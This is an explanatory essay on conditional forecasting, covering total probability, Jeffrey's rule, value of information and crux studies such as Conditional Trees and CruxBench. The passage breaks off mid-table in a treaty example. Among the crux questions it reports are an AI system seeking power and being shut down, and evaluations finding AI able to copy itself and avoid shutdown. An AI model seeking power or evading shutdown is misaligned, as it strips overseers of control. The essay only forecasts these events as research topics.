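# Conditional forecasts: how one event changes a forecast, and how far the forecast rests on single assumptions

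## How a conditional forecast is tied to the overall forecast

A conditional forecast is the probability a forecaster gives to a future event, supposing that some other event does or does not happen. For example, an economist might put the chance of a recession next year at 25%, and at 45% supposing that the price of oil doubles. The first figure is an ordinary forecast and the second is a conditional one. Comparing them shows how much the economist's view depends on oil, which the 25% alone does not show. A forecaster can make the same comparison for an assumption inside a model, such as the continuation of a trend, by supposing it true or false.

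Probability here means a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecast of 30% does not need a long run of repeated trials behind it. Forecasts must still follow the ordinary rules of probability, and those rules are enough to tie a conditional forecast to the overall one. Hanti Lin (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, states them for a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true: no possibility has a negative probability, the probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of any statement is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true.

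### Four numbers and one equation

Call the event that the forecaster ultimately cares about the target question, U, and the event she supposes true or false the condition, C. Four numbers then describe her view. The probability of C is q, and the overall probability of U is p. The probability of U if C holds is p1, and the probability of U if C does not hold is p0. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a benchmark that grades language models on the forecasting questions they propose, define the same four quantities and join them by the law of total probability:

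p = q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0

Suppose a government has promised a bridge. U is "the bridge is open to traffic by the end of 2030", and C is "parliament votes the full construction budget this year". A forecaster thinks C is unlikely and gives it a 20% chance, so q = 0.2. If C happens, she gives the bridge a 60% chance of opening in time, so p1 = 0.6. If C does not happen, the money may still come later or in part, and she gives the bridge a 22.5% chance, so p0 = 0.225. Her overall forecast must then be p = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30.

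The two products are entries in what statisticians call the joint distribution, the probabilities of the four combinations of events:

| | Bridge open by end of 2030 | Not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget passes | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Full budget fails | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A conditional forecast is one cell divided by its row total, so p1 is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 and p0 is 0.18 / 0.80 = 0.225. These two forecasts alone obscure how much each row contributes to the overall forecast. Although a successful vote would double the bridge's chances from 0.30 to 0.60, three fifths of the overall 0.30 comes from the row in which the vote fails, because that row is much more likely.

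### Supposing, learning, and changing one's mind about the odds

"Revising the forecast on C" can mean three different things, and people slide between them easily.

The forecaster can suppose C without taking a view on whether C will happen. She looks only at the top row, which gives 0.6. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti's betting version of this, in which p1 is the price she would now think fair for a bet on U that takes effect only if C occurs. For the bridge, she would think $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens in time and is refunded if parliament rejects the budget. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2023) scores its paired conditional questions in much the same way. It asks for one forecast supposing the condition occurs and another supposing it doesn't, and once the condition has resolved,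 it scores only the forecast for the branch that occurred.

Learning C is an event in the forecaster's life. The budget passes, she strikes out the bottom row, and she scales up the top row until it sums to 1, so that 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.6 and 0.4. Her overall forecast is now what p1 was. This is conditionalization, the standard rule for revising on evidence, and it carries a proviso: C must be everything she has learned. If she also hears that parliament attached a two-year environmental review to the money, 0.6 is no longer the right number. (Whether people who learn C in fact end up where they said they would is a separate, empirical matter.)

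The proviso is easier to break than it looks. *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) discusses the three prisoners puzzle. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and each is equally likely to be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. Conditioning on "b will die" raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But a has learned something more specific, that the jailer named b. If the jailer would have picked at random between b and c had a been pardoned, a's chance stays at 1/3. Similarly, a forecaster who hears of C from someone with a choice about what to report learns both that C happened and that this person chose to report it.

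The remaining case is the most common one in practice. Nothing has happened yet, but C has come to look more or less likely. Suppose a party that had opposed the budget hints that it will abstain, and the forecaster raises q from 0.2 to 0.5. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the rule that now bears his name for changes of this kind. For a single condition it is

new p = (new q)·p1 + (1 − new q)·p0

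which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.4125. The equation is the law of total probability again, with one fresh number in it. If the new q is 1 the rule turns into ordinary conditionalization. Jeffrey's own illustration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, has a gambler who knows that the horse Mudrunner runs well on mud. She looks up at a very dark sky and becomes more confident of a muddy course, though not certain of it, and so more confident that Mudrunner will win.

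### When the conditional forecasts may stay where they are

Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the news that changed q did not change p1 or p0. Philosophers call this requirement rigidity, and Jeffrey himself denied that it holds in general, according to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022). Diaconis and Zabell (1982) describe it as a psychological condition that the person must check each time, and remark that "Mathematics has nothing to offer here." Their example is a radio recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. A listener who thinks she recognises Olivier's voice can shift her odds between the two actors without changing her other conditional beliefs, unless the sound quality also reveals the date of the recording.

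In the bridge example, keeping p1 and p0 fixed can be wrong for two reasons. First, the party may be abstaining because engineers have found a cheaper design, which makes the bridge likelier to open whether or not parliament votes the full sum this year, so both p1 and p0 should rise. The second reason is harder to notice: p0 is itself an average over the ways in which C can fail. Suppose the 0.8 consists of a 0.3 chance that parliament votes half the money, with the bridge then 30% likely to open on time, and a 0.5 chance that it votes nothing, with the bridge then 18% likely. These contribute 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.8 gives the earlier p0 of 0.225. If the news then moves 0.3 of probability from the no-money case to the full budget, half funding makes up a larger share of the remaining failures. This raises p0 to 0.252 and makes the overall forecast 0.426 instead of 0.4125. The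 error is small here, but it grows with the difference between the kinds of failure. Listing the outcomes separately avoids it, since Jeffrey's rule works for any number of exclusive outcomes, not just for C and its absence.

A deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jonathan Weisberg, is that Jeffrey's rule can fail when someone later learns that her evidence was unreliable. For example, someone who sees a jelly bean that looks red becomes more confident that it is red, but her confidence should fall back if she then learns that the lighting is deceptive. Before she looked, the lighting had no bearing on the colour, and Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" and "not red", preserves that irrelevance. So the rule can't produce the belief she ought to have, in which the lighting now matters a great deal. The hint about abstaining raises the same problem. A forecaster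 who raised q because of a newspaper report should lower it again if the newspaper proves unreliable, but q, p1 and p0 don't record that dependence. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) also shows formally that, once the model includes the possible ways of obtaining an observation, Jeffrey's rule on the simple list of outcomes is correct only under even stricter conditions than those for ordinary conditioning.

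I think the rule is still a good first step for forecasting, but it needs a check. The check is to ask, each time q changes, whether the reason for the change would also have changed the forecast given that C happens or the forecast given that it doesn't.

### The gap as a measure of dependence

With p1 and p0 fixed, p changes linearly with q, from p0 when q is 0 to p1 when q is 1. The slope is p1 − p0, which is the gap, or the difference the condition makes to the forecast. For the bridge, the gap is 0.375, so raising the chance of the vote by ten points raises the chance of the bridge by 3.75 points. This is why raising q by 0.3 added 0.1125 to p.

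The gap therefore measures assumption dependence, the degree to which a forecast changes when one assumption behind it changes. A second forecaster might agree that the vote has a 20% chance and the bridge a 30% chance, yet believe that the vote has no bearing on the bridge, so that p1 and p0 are both 0.30. News about the vote would then change the first forecaster's estimate for the bridge but not the second's. Metaculus gives this as a reason for asking conditional questions, since two people can agree on the chances of both events and still hold very different models of how the events are related. In the platform's example, the community put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% of the search market and at 44% if it did not, a gap of 12 points.

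In the extreme case, a forecaster takes the budget for granted without noticing and reports 0.6 as her overall forecast. The overstatement is (1 − q) times the gap, here 0.30, so it is large when the assumption is both influential and doubtful. The gap alone doesn't reflect how doubtful the assumption is, so measures such as value of information (how much learning whether C holds is expected to reduce uncertainty about U) also use q.

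### What the equation rules out

Since p is an average of p1 and p0, it must lie between them. If supposing that the vote passes raises the forecast, then supposing that it fails must lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation of this rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. Someone watching a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it plausible, but the two are inconsistent, because the court's belief in the woman's guilt before it heard about her life should already have been as high as the average of what it would believe after hearing that her life was evil and after hearing that it was good.

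The constraint applies to size as well as direction. Subtracting p from both sides of the law of total probability gives

q·(p1 − p) + (1 − q)·(p0 − p) = 0

so the revisions that a forecaster expects, each weighted by its probability, cancel out. For the bridge, a 0.2 chance of going up by 0.30 balances a 0.8 chance of going down by 0.075, and both products are 0.06. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence. Statisticians know it as a case of the law of iterated expectations.

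The ratio of the two revisions is (1 − q) to q, which is 4 to 1 for the vote and 99 to 1 for an event with one chance in a hundred. Even if such a rare event would make the bridge certain, raising the forecast from 0.30 to 1, its failure to happen would lower the forecast by only 0.70 / 99, or about 0.7 of a percentage point. A forecaster who expects to drop five points if the rare event doesn't happen has inconsistent probabilities. There is also a limit on how far a likely event can raise the forecast. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.30, then p1 cannot exceed one third, because 0.9 × p1 cannot exceed 0.30. The forecast already mostly accounts for an event that the forecaster expects, so only the event's absence could change it much.

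Coherence constrains a conditional forecast much less when the condition is unlikely. If q is 0.01, changing p1 from 0.2 to 0.9 moves the overall forecast by only 0.7 of a percentage point, well within the rounding that most people apply. If q is exactly 0, the equation does not restrict p1 at all, and dividing a cell by its row total means dividing by zero. So when someone gives a forecast conditional on a very unlikely event, its consistency with the rest of her numbers is not reassuring, because almost any answer would be consistent.

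All this applies to the conditional forecasts a person holds today. It applies to the forecasts she will make tomorrow only if she expects to revise by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple exception, due to William Talbott. A woman eating spaghetti is sure that she is eating spaghetti and that in a year she will have forgotten what she had. She expects her confidence to fall, yet she is reasonable now. A forecaster who expects her own numbers to drift, without a reason such as forgetting, should revise them now.

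### Repairing numbers that do not fit

People who answer the four questions separately often give answers that don't satisfy the equation. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an expert who gives a target question 10% without much thought. She then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the target with and without it. These three answers imply 13%. The essay leaves the mismatch in place and treats it as a sign that thinking about the related event changed the expert's mind. It could also mean that the 10% was careless, or that one of the three later answers was.

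Any three of the four numbers determine the fourth, and this gives a practical way to look for the culprit. Let the bridge forecaster keep q = 0.2, p1 = 0.6 and p0 = 0.225 but announce an overall forecast of 0.40. She can restore the equation by changing one number, and the size of the change differs greatly:

| Number she changes | Stated | Value that restores the equation |
|---|---|---|
| p, overall forecast | 0.40 | 0.30 |
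| q, chance of the vote | 0.20 | 0.467 |
| p1, forecast if it passes | 0.60 | 1.10 (impossible) |
| p0, forecast if it fails | 0.225 | 0.35 |

So p1 cannot be the only mistake. She has to ask whether the vote is really close to even, whether the bridge has a 35% chance without it, and whether 0.40 was just a first impression. The equation doesn't show which number is wrong, so it is sensible to keep those with the best independent evidence, such as a count of the votes in parliament for q or the record of similar bridges for p.

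An error in q changes p by the size of the error multiplied by the gap between p1 and p0. An error in p1 is multiplied by q, and an error in p0 by 1 − q. For the bridge, an error of 10 points in p1 shifts the overall forecast by only 2 points, while the same error in p0 shifts it by 8. The estimate of p0 therefore deserves more care, even though the dramatic scenario attracts more attention.

If the forecaster leaves her numbers as they are and is willing to bet on them, she can be made to lose money whatever happens. At her stated odds she would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the bridge opens. She would sell the same $100 ticket for $60, refundable if the budget fails, and another for $22.50, refundable if the budget passes. Only one of the two sales will stand, and if the bridge opens, the $100 she collects on the ticket she bought covers the $100 she owes. That leaves her $20 up if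 the budget passes and $17.50 down if it fails. At q = 0.2 she would also sell, for $7.50, a ticket worth $37.50 if the budget passes. She is then $10 down in either case, which is her ten-point discrepancy on a $100 stake. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics answer that a sure loss is only a practical reason to be coherent, and that a person may hate betting. Another argument, which doesn't involve money, is that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief there is a coherent set that comes closer to the truth however things turn out.

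### Forecasts of dates

A forecast of when something will happen is a distribution over dates rather than a single number p. The equation still holds for each date, because "open by the end of 2030" and "open by the end of 2033" are each ordinary events. If F(t) is the probability that the bridge is open by date t, and F1(t) and F0(t) are that probability if the budget vote passes and if it fails, then F(t) = q·F1(t) + (1 − q)·F0(t). The gap between F1(t) and F0(t) varies with the date. It may be 0.375 for 2030, wider for 2033, and close to zero for 2060. Medians do not average this way. Suppose the bridge has an even chance of being open by the end of 2029 if the vote passes and by the end of 2035 if it fails. Weighting those dates by 0.2 and 0.8 gives late 2034. But if the chance of an opening by the end of 2033 is 0.9 with the vote and 0.4 without it, the overall chance by then is 0.18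 + 0.32 = 0.50, so the true median is the end of 2033. Combining conditional forecasts of dates therefore requires averaging the probabilities at each date before finding the median.

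## Measuring how much an event matters to a forecast

The gap between p1 and p0 shows how strongly a forecast depends on an event, but it leaves out how likely the event is. Someone who can follow only a few developments should consider both when choosing which to follow. Suppose the bridge forecaster also considers a much stranger event than the budget vote, in which a neighbouring country offers to pay for the bridge and sends its army engineers to build it. She gives this a 1% chance, and if it happened she would put the bridge's chance of opening by the end of 2030 at 95%. Her overall forecast is still 30%, so her forecast if the event doesn't happen must be 29.3%.

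| Measure | Budget vote | Foreign offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event, q | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forecast if it happens, p1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Forecast if it doesn't, p0 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| Gap, p1 − p0 | 0.375 | 0.657 |
| Ratio, p1/p | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 44 |
| Expected size of the revision | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| Value of information, in bits | 0.072 | 0.014 |

The foreign offer has the larger gap and ratios, but the vote has the larger expected revision and value of information, which also depend on q.

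### What the ratios leave out

The ratio p1/p is the factor by which the event would multiply the forecast. It is easy to explain, but it can't exceed 1/p. Someone who starts at 50% can at most double her forecast, while someone who starts at 0.1% can multiply hers by up to a thousand. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare people whose initial forecasts are far apart.

The likelihood ratio has no such ceiling. It is the probability of the event if the bridge will open on time, divided by its probability if the bridge won't. In the joint distribution, the budget passes in 0.12 / 0.30 = 40% of the cases in which the bridge opens on time and in 0.08 / 0.70 = 11.4% of the cases in which it doesn't, so the ratio is 40 / 11.4 = 3.5. The forecaster multiplies her odds by this number when the budget passes, so odds of 3 to 7 become 10.5 to 7, which is 60%. Two people with very different overall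 forecasts can agree on a likelihood ratio, which makes it a good way to state the strength of evidence. But it measures only the effect of the event if it happens, so the foreign offer would still have a ratio of 44 if its probability were one in a million.

The expected size of the revision does take q into account. For the vote it is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.075, or 12 percentage points, and for the offer it is 1.3 points. Dai and colleagues list the main families of measures and call this one "impact". They prefer a measure based on uncertainty, and warn that different measures can rank the same questions differently.

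### Value of information

Their measure starts from entropy, which expresses how uncertain a yes-or-no forecast is:

H(x) = −x·log2(x) − (1 − x)·log2(1 − x)

Entropy is 1 bit for a forecast of 50%, zero for a forecast of 0 or 100%, and 0.881 bits for the bridge at 30%. Value of information is the amount by which the forecaster expects her entropy to fall when she learns whether the event happened:

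VOI = H(p) − q·H(p1) − (1 − q)·H(p0)

For the vote, the value of information is 0.881 − 0.2 × 0.971 − 0.8 × 0.769 = 0.072 bits, or about 8% of H(p). For the foreign offer, it is 0.881 − 0.01 × 0.286 − 0.99 × 0.873 = 0.014 bits, or 1.6%. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, the value of information is the improvement in score she expects from learning, before she makes her final forecast, whether the event occurs.

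Why does the bigger shift carry less information? For moderate forecasts and moderate revisions there is a handy approximation, which follows from an expansion in the appendix to *CruxBench*:

VOI ≈ q·(1 − q)·gap² / (1.39·p·(1 − p))

The quantity q·(1 − q)·gap² also underlies the variance-based indices of sensitivity analysis. The offer's gap is 1.75 times the vote's, so its squared gap is about three times as large. But q·(1 − q) is about sixteen times as large for the vote (0.16) as for the offer (0.0099). The forecaster will almost always learn that no offer came, which barely moves her forecast. Even if the offer made the bridge certain, its value of information would be only 0.018 bits. An event with a 99% chance of happening also has a low value of information, because she already expects it.

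Entropy gives extra weight to events that could make the outcome certain, and this can reverse a ranking. If the offer had a 5% chance and would make the bridge certain to open on time, the expected revision would be 7 points, well below the vote's 12, but the value of information would be 0.091 bits, above the vote's 0.072. Probability theory doesn't make entropy the right choice here. It suits someone who wants to end up with a forecast close to 0% or 100%.

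### When an unlikely event still deserves attention

Someone making a decision may instead want to know how much money they would gain by learning an event's outcome in advance. For example, a ferry company must choose whether to order a new boat, which earns $4 million if the bridge isn't open by the end of 2030 and loses $1 million if it is. The company should order unless the chance of the bridge exceeds 80%. It would order at the current 30%, and it would still order if the budget passed and the chance rose to 60%, or if the budget failed and the chance fell. Learning the result of the vote is therefore worth nothing to the company, even though the vote provides 0.072 bits of information about the bridge. The foreign offer would raise the chance to 95%, where ordering the boat loses $750,000 on average, so the company would cancel. If the offer has a 1% chance, knowing about it in time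 is worth 1% of $750,000, or $7,500.

The unlikely event matters to the ferry company because it is the only one that would change the decision. An unlikely event may also matter when the losses would be very large, or when watching for it takes almost no effort. Value of information in bits is a good guide to what a forecaster should research, but it is less useful for deciding which events an organisation should plan for.

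### Asking people which events matter

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to come up with events that could then be ranked by how much they matter to a forecast. Their target question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's forecast of the target.

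They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or on risks to human survival, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of high accuracy. The interviewer first asked for an overall probability of extinction. The interviewee then suggested events, usually by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot, picked the best one and described it in detail. They repeated this for two later dates. The organisers promised $1,000 for any question that ended up among the most valuable. Even so, the interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier and less dramatic ones. They also regretted not asking for the probability of each event during the interview. Both remarks fit the arithmetic above, since people who consider only p1 will think of the foreign offer before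 the budget vote.

Staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions for resolving yes or no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then picked a smaller set, based partly on these quick scores, and asked the same people to spend about 20 minutes on each. The forecasters gave q, p1 and p, which determine p0 by the law of total probability.

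The study scores each question by its percentage of maximum value of information:

percentage of maximum = [q·KL(p1, p) + (1 − q)·KL(p0, p)] / H(p)

where KL(x, p) = x·log2(x/p) + (1 − x)·log2((1 − x)/(1 − p))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far a revised forecast x is from the original forecast p. For the vote, it is 0.277 bits if the budget passes and 0.020 if it fails. The weighted average, 0.2 × 0.277 + 0.8 × 0.020, is again 0.072, so the top line equals the earlier entropy formula. The two formulas agree only on average, though a footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates them for a single outcome. For example, if the budget passes, entropy rises from 0.881 to 0.971, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 30% is.

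H(p) is the maximum because no information can do more than settle the target question. Dividing by it makes it possible to compare people who start with very different forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. If his forecasts are coherent, he must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his forecast to 0.1%. Any crux will have a tiny value of information for him in bits, because he starts with so little uncertainty.

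These questions scored highest among the superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%:

| Event | Deadline | Average chance | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or going online | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% |
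| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% |

For comparison, the researchers took ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, chosen mainly by how many people had forecast on them. The highest score among the ten was 0.28%, for a question on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the alignment of superintelligent AI. Nine of the 13 interview questions that reached the longer surveys scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant.

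This ninefold advantage should be discounted somewhat. The researchers had picked nine of the 13 interview questions for their high scores in the quick first round, given by the same eight superforecasters, by colleagues standing in for more worried experts, or by both. They had picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, platforms don't try to find questions that inform a distant outcome, so a deliberate search should find more informative ones.

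The ratings also depend heavily on individual forecasters. One superforecaster gave the loss of access to money, votes and movement only a 0.5% chance by 2030, but said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%, well below the published 3.55%. The average ratio p1/p for this question is even more misleading. It was 13, although the other seven forecasters averaged about 1; three of them did not change their forecast and one lowered it. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order in the table could easily change with eight different forecasters.

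Yet the arithmetic behind the outlying answer is correct. An event with a 0.5% chance can be highly informative if the target is also very unlikely, though the bridge example might suggest otherwise. This forecaster gave extinction a probability of 0.001, and half of that (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005) came from the scenario where the event happens. The foreign offer, by contrast, accounts for only 0.0095 of the bridge's 0.30, or about 3%. A rare event can matter to the forecast of a rare target if it is one of the main ways the target could happen.

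Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered random subsets of the questions, so each question had four to six respondents. Their average forecast of extinction was 17%. The loss of access to money, votes and movement ranked first among the 2030 questions for them too, but at only 1.26% of the maximum. Their highest score, 14.7%, was for whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 with both general abilities and good evidence of alignment, a question that scored 0.37% among the superforecasters. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute warned against reading much into any one of the experts' numbers.

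### Events that would narrow a disagreement

A crux that is informative for two people separately may not reduce the disagreement between them. For example, the second forecaster from the previous section also gives the bridge a 30% chance but thinks the vote is irrelevant to it, so the two forecasters agree today but will disagree after the vote.

McCaslin and colleagues use a measure called value of discrimination. They measure two people's current disagreement by how much each would gain in expected score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. In the same way, they calculate the disagreement there would be if the crux happens and if it doesn't. They then average these two disagreements, using a compromise between the two people's values of q, and subtract the result from the current disagreement. A positive value means that learning whether the crux happens should bring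 the two people closer. The value is negative for the two forecasters who agree on 30%.

At the other extreme, two forecasters might disagree only about whether the budget will pass. Both give the bridge a 60% chance if the budget passes and 22.5% if it fails, but the optimist gives the budget a 90% chance of passing and the pessimist 10%. Their overall forecasts are therefore 56% and 26%, but they will agree once parliament has voted.

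That happens only because they expect different results. If two people give a crux the same probability, each person's average forecast after it resolves equals their forecast today, so the average difference between them also equals today's difference. If one outcome would narrow the difference, the other would widen it. The value of discrimination can't be positive in that case, because Kullback–Leibler divergence is jointly convex in the two forecasts. Events whose likelihood the parties dispute are therefore a good place to start looking for a question that could settle their disagreement.

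The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for such questions. The project brought together 22 people, 11 of them sceptical and 11 concerned about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other participants were domain experts. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued and proposed cruxes, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published an account of the project in *Risk Analysis*,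 titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

One of the best cruxes the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, would become more worried if this happened. The concerned group would be relieved if several more years of progress passed without such a finding.

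Useful cruxes did exist. For at least half the people in each camp, the answer to some question would be at least 5 to 10% as informative as knowing the final outcome. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. The camps largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics, and no question that resolves in 2030 can test that difference directly.

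The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would do much to reduce the disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is too strong as a general claim, since the optimist and the pessimist about the budget are 30 points apart and a single vote settles their disagreement. It is more plausible for groups that have already argued for weeks over what to expect in the near future. The Institute also proposes searching for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's mind. These would mostly score low on value of discrimination, but they are the kind of event that mattered to the ferry company.

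### Estimating the value of information from prices

Dai and colleagues measure revisions that took place, whereas people in both studies above reported what they would think if something happened. They use Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. For each of 293 questions, they chose a window of up to 30 days. They gave eight language models the same news articles from before the window, up to ten per question, and asked each model to write one crux that would resolve within it. Another model then determined the answer to each crux and when it became known. The researchers compared the target question's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after.

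Only one branch ever occurs. If the budget passes, nobody sees what the price would have been after a defeat, and nobody observes q, the probability that it would pass. We can still score each crux by the KL divergence between the new price and the old, and average the scores over many cruxes. In the bridge example, a passed budget would score 0.277 bits and a failed one 0.020. Neither score equals the vote's value of information, but the expected score does, at 0.072 bits, because the vote passes with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.8. The method can therefore grade a model on hundreds of cruxes, though it cannot grade any single crux.

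The drop in entropy would also be right on average, but it would score the budget's passing at −0.09 bits even though that doubled the forecast. Dai and colleagues preferred the divergence because it cannot be negative and its estimates varied less in 78 of 121 simulated settings.

Both estimators assume that prices behave like coherent beliefs, so that the later price equals the earlier one on average. The researchers found that this held almost exactly across 2,088 pairs of prices.

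| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest of the eight) | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than a moment chosen at random, and Dai and colleagues did not correct these tests for the number of models. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their general capability, as measured by an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. With eight models, a conventional 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, so it is fairly certain to be positive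 but could be much weaker than 0.90. The study leaves out the newest models because their training data might contain the answers to questions that have already resolved.

### Whether a price move measures the crux or other news

The score counts every price move as a gain, so unrelated news in the same 48 hours raises it, and so does noise. A random moment scores 0.007 bits, nearly half the best model's total, which gives an idea of how large this effect is. Subtracting that baseline helps only if the dates that models choose are otherwise ordinary. A model that writes questions about summits and court dates will pick days when a lot happens, so it could beat the baseline even if its questions had little bearing on the target.

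One case in the appendix concerns whether NewJeans, a pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The price jumped on 12 November, when the group's return was announced. GPT-5.4's crux was whether the group or the label would announce talks about restarting its activities. Llama 3.3 70B's was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. Both cruxes received 0.502 bits, but a "yes" to the second reveals very little, since the statement might have been that the group was finished. Traders learned the content of the announcement, which is far more than the answer to that crux. The proviso on conditioning applies here too, because the price after an event equals p1 only if traders have learned nothing else.

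A good question can also get a low score because of timing. Another target question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Several models generated a question about whether the police would arrest a suspect. When the police arrested two, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, for a score of 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had already adjusted, so this question scored 0.002 bits. Someone choosing between the two questions before the arrests would have found them almost equally useful. Their scores differ because *CruxBench* measures what remains to be learned just before the answer arrives. *Conditional Trees* instead measures what a forecaster could learn starting from today's view.

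The same problem affects the 64% of cruxes that resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. The lack of an event may well have been informative, but traders had weeks to adjust to it, so little of that adjustment was left for the final day.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute a price move to the crux alone. They mainly reply that different models tend to propose similar cruxes, but this shows only that the same events are salient to the models. The check on average prices doesn't help either, because it would give the same result if other news caused every move.

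A better test in the same study does not use prices at the moment of resolution. Three other language models forecast the target questions twice from the same articles, once without a crux and once with a crux and its answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176, so the answers added useful information beyond the articles. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 reduced the error only slightly and did not help the forecasters distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements and statements of intent, which can coincide with large price moves but be weak evidence of how the target question will turn out.

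## Why a conditional forecast does not show what the event would cause

A successful budget vote would raise the bridge forecast from 30% to 60%, but the money may not account for the whole rise. A parliament that votes the full sum probably also has a stable majority and an uncontroversial design, and both would help the bridge even if the money came from elsewhere. The forecast given the vote, p1, reflects both what the vote would reveal about the country and what it would cause. This makes p1 useful for knowing what to believe after the vote, but it can badly mislead someone deciding how to vote.

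### A treaty that lowers the risk and raises the forecast

Suppose a dangerous technology could cause a catastrophe this century, and states might agree on a treaty to control it. There is a 20% chance that a smaller disaster with the same technology happens first. States adopt the treaty with probability 60% after a smaller disaster and 5% otherwise. The treaty reduces the risk of catastrophe either way, from 10% to 6% after a smaller disaster and from 1% to 0.6% without one.

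| World | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, treaty | 0.12 | 6% | 0.00720 |
| Disaster, no treaty | 0.08 | 10% | 0.00800 |
| No disaster, treaty | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.00024 |
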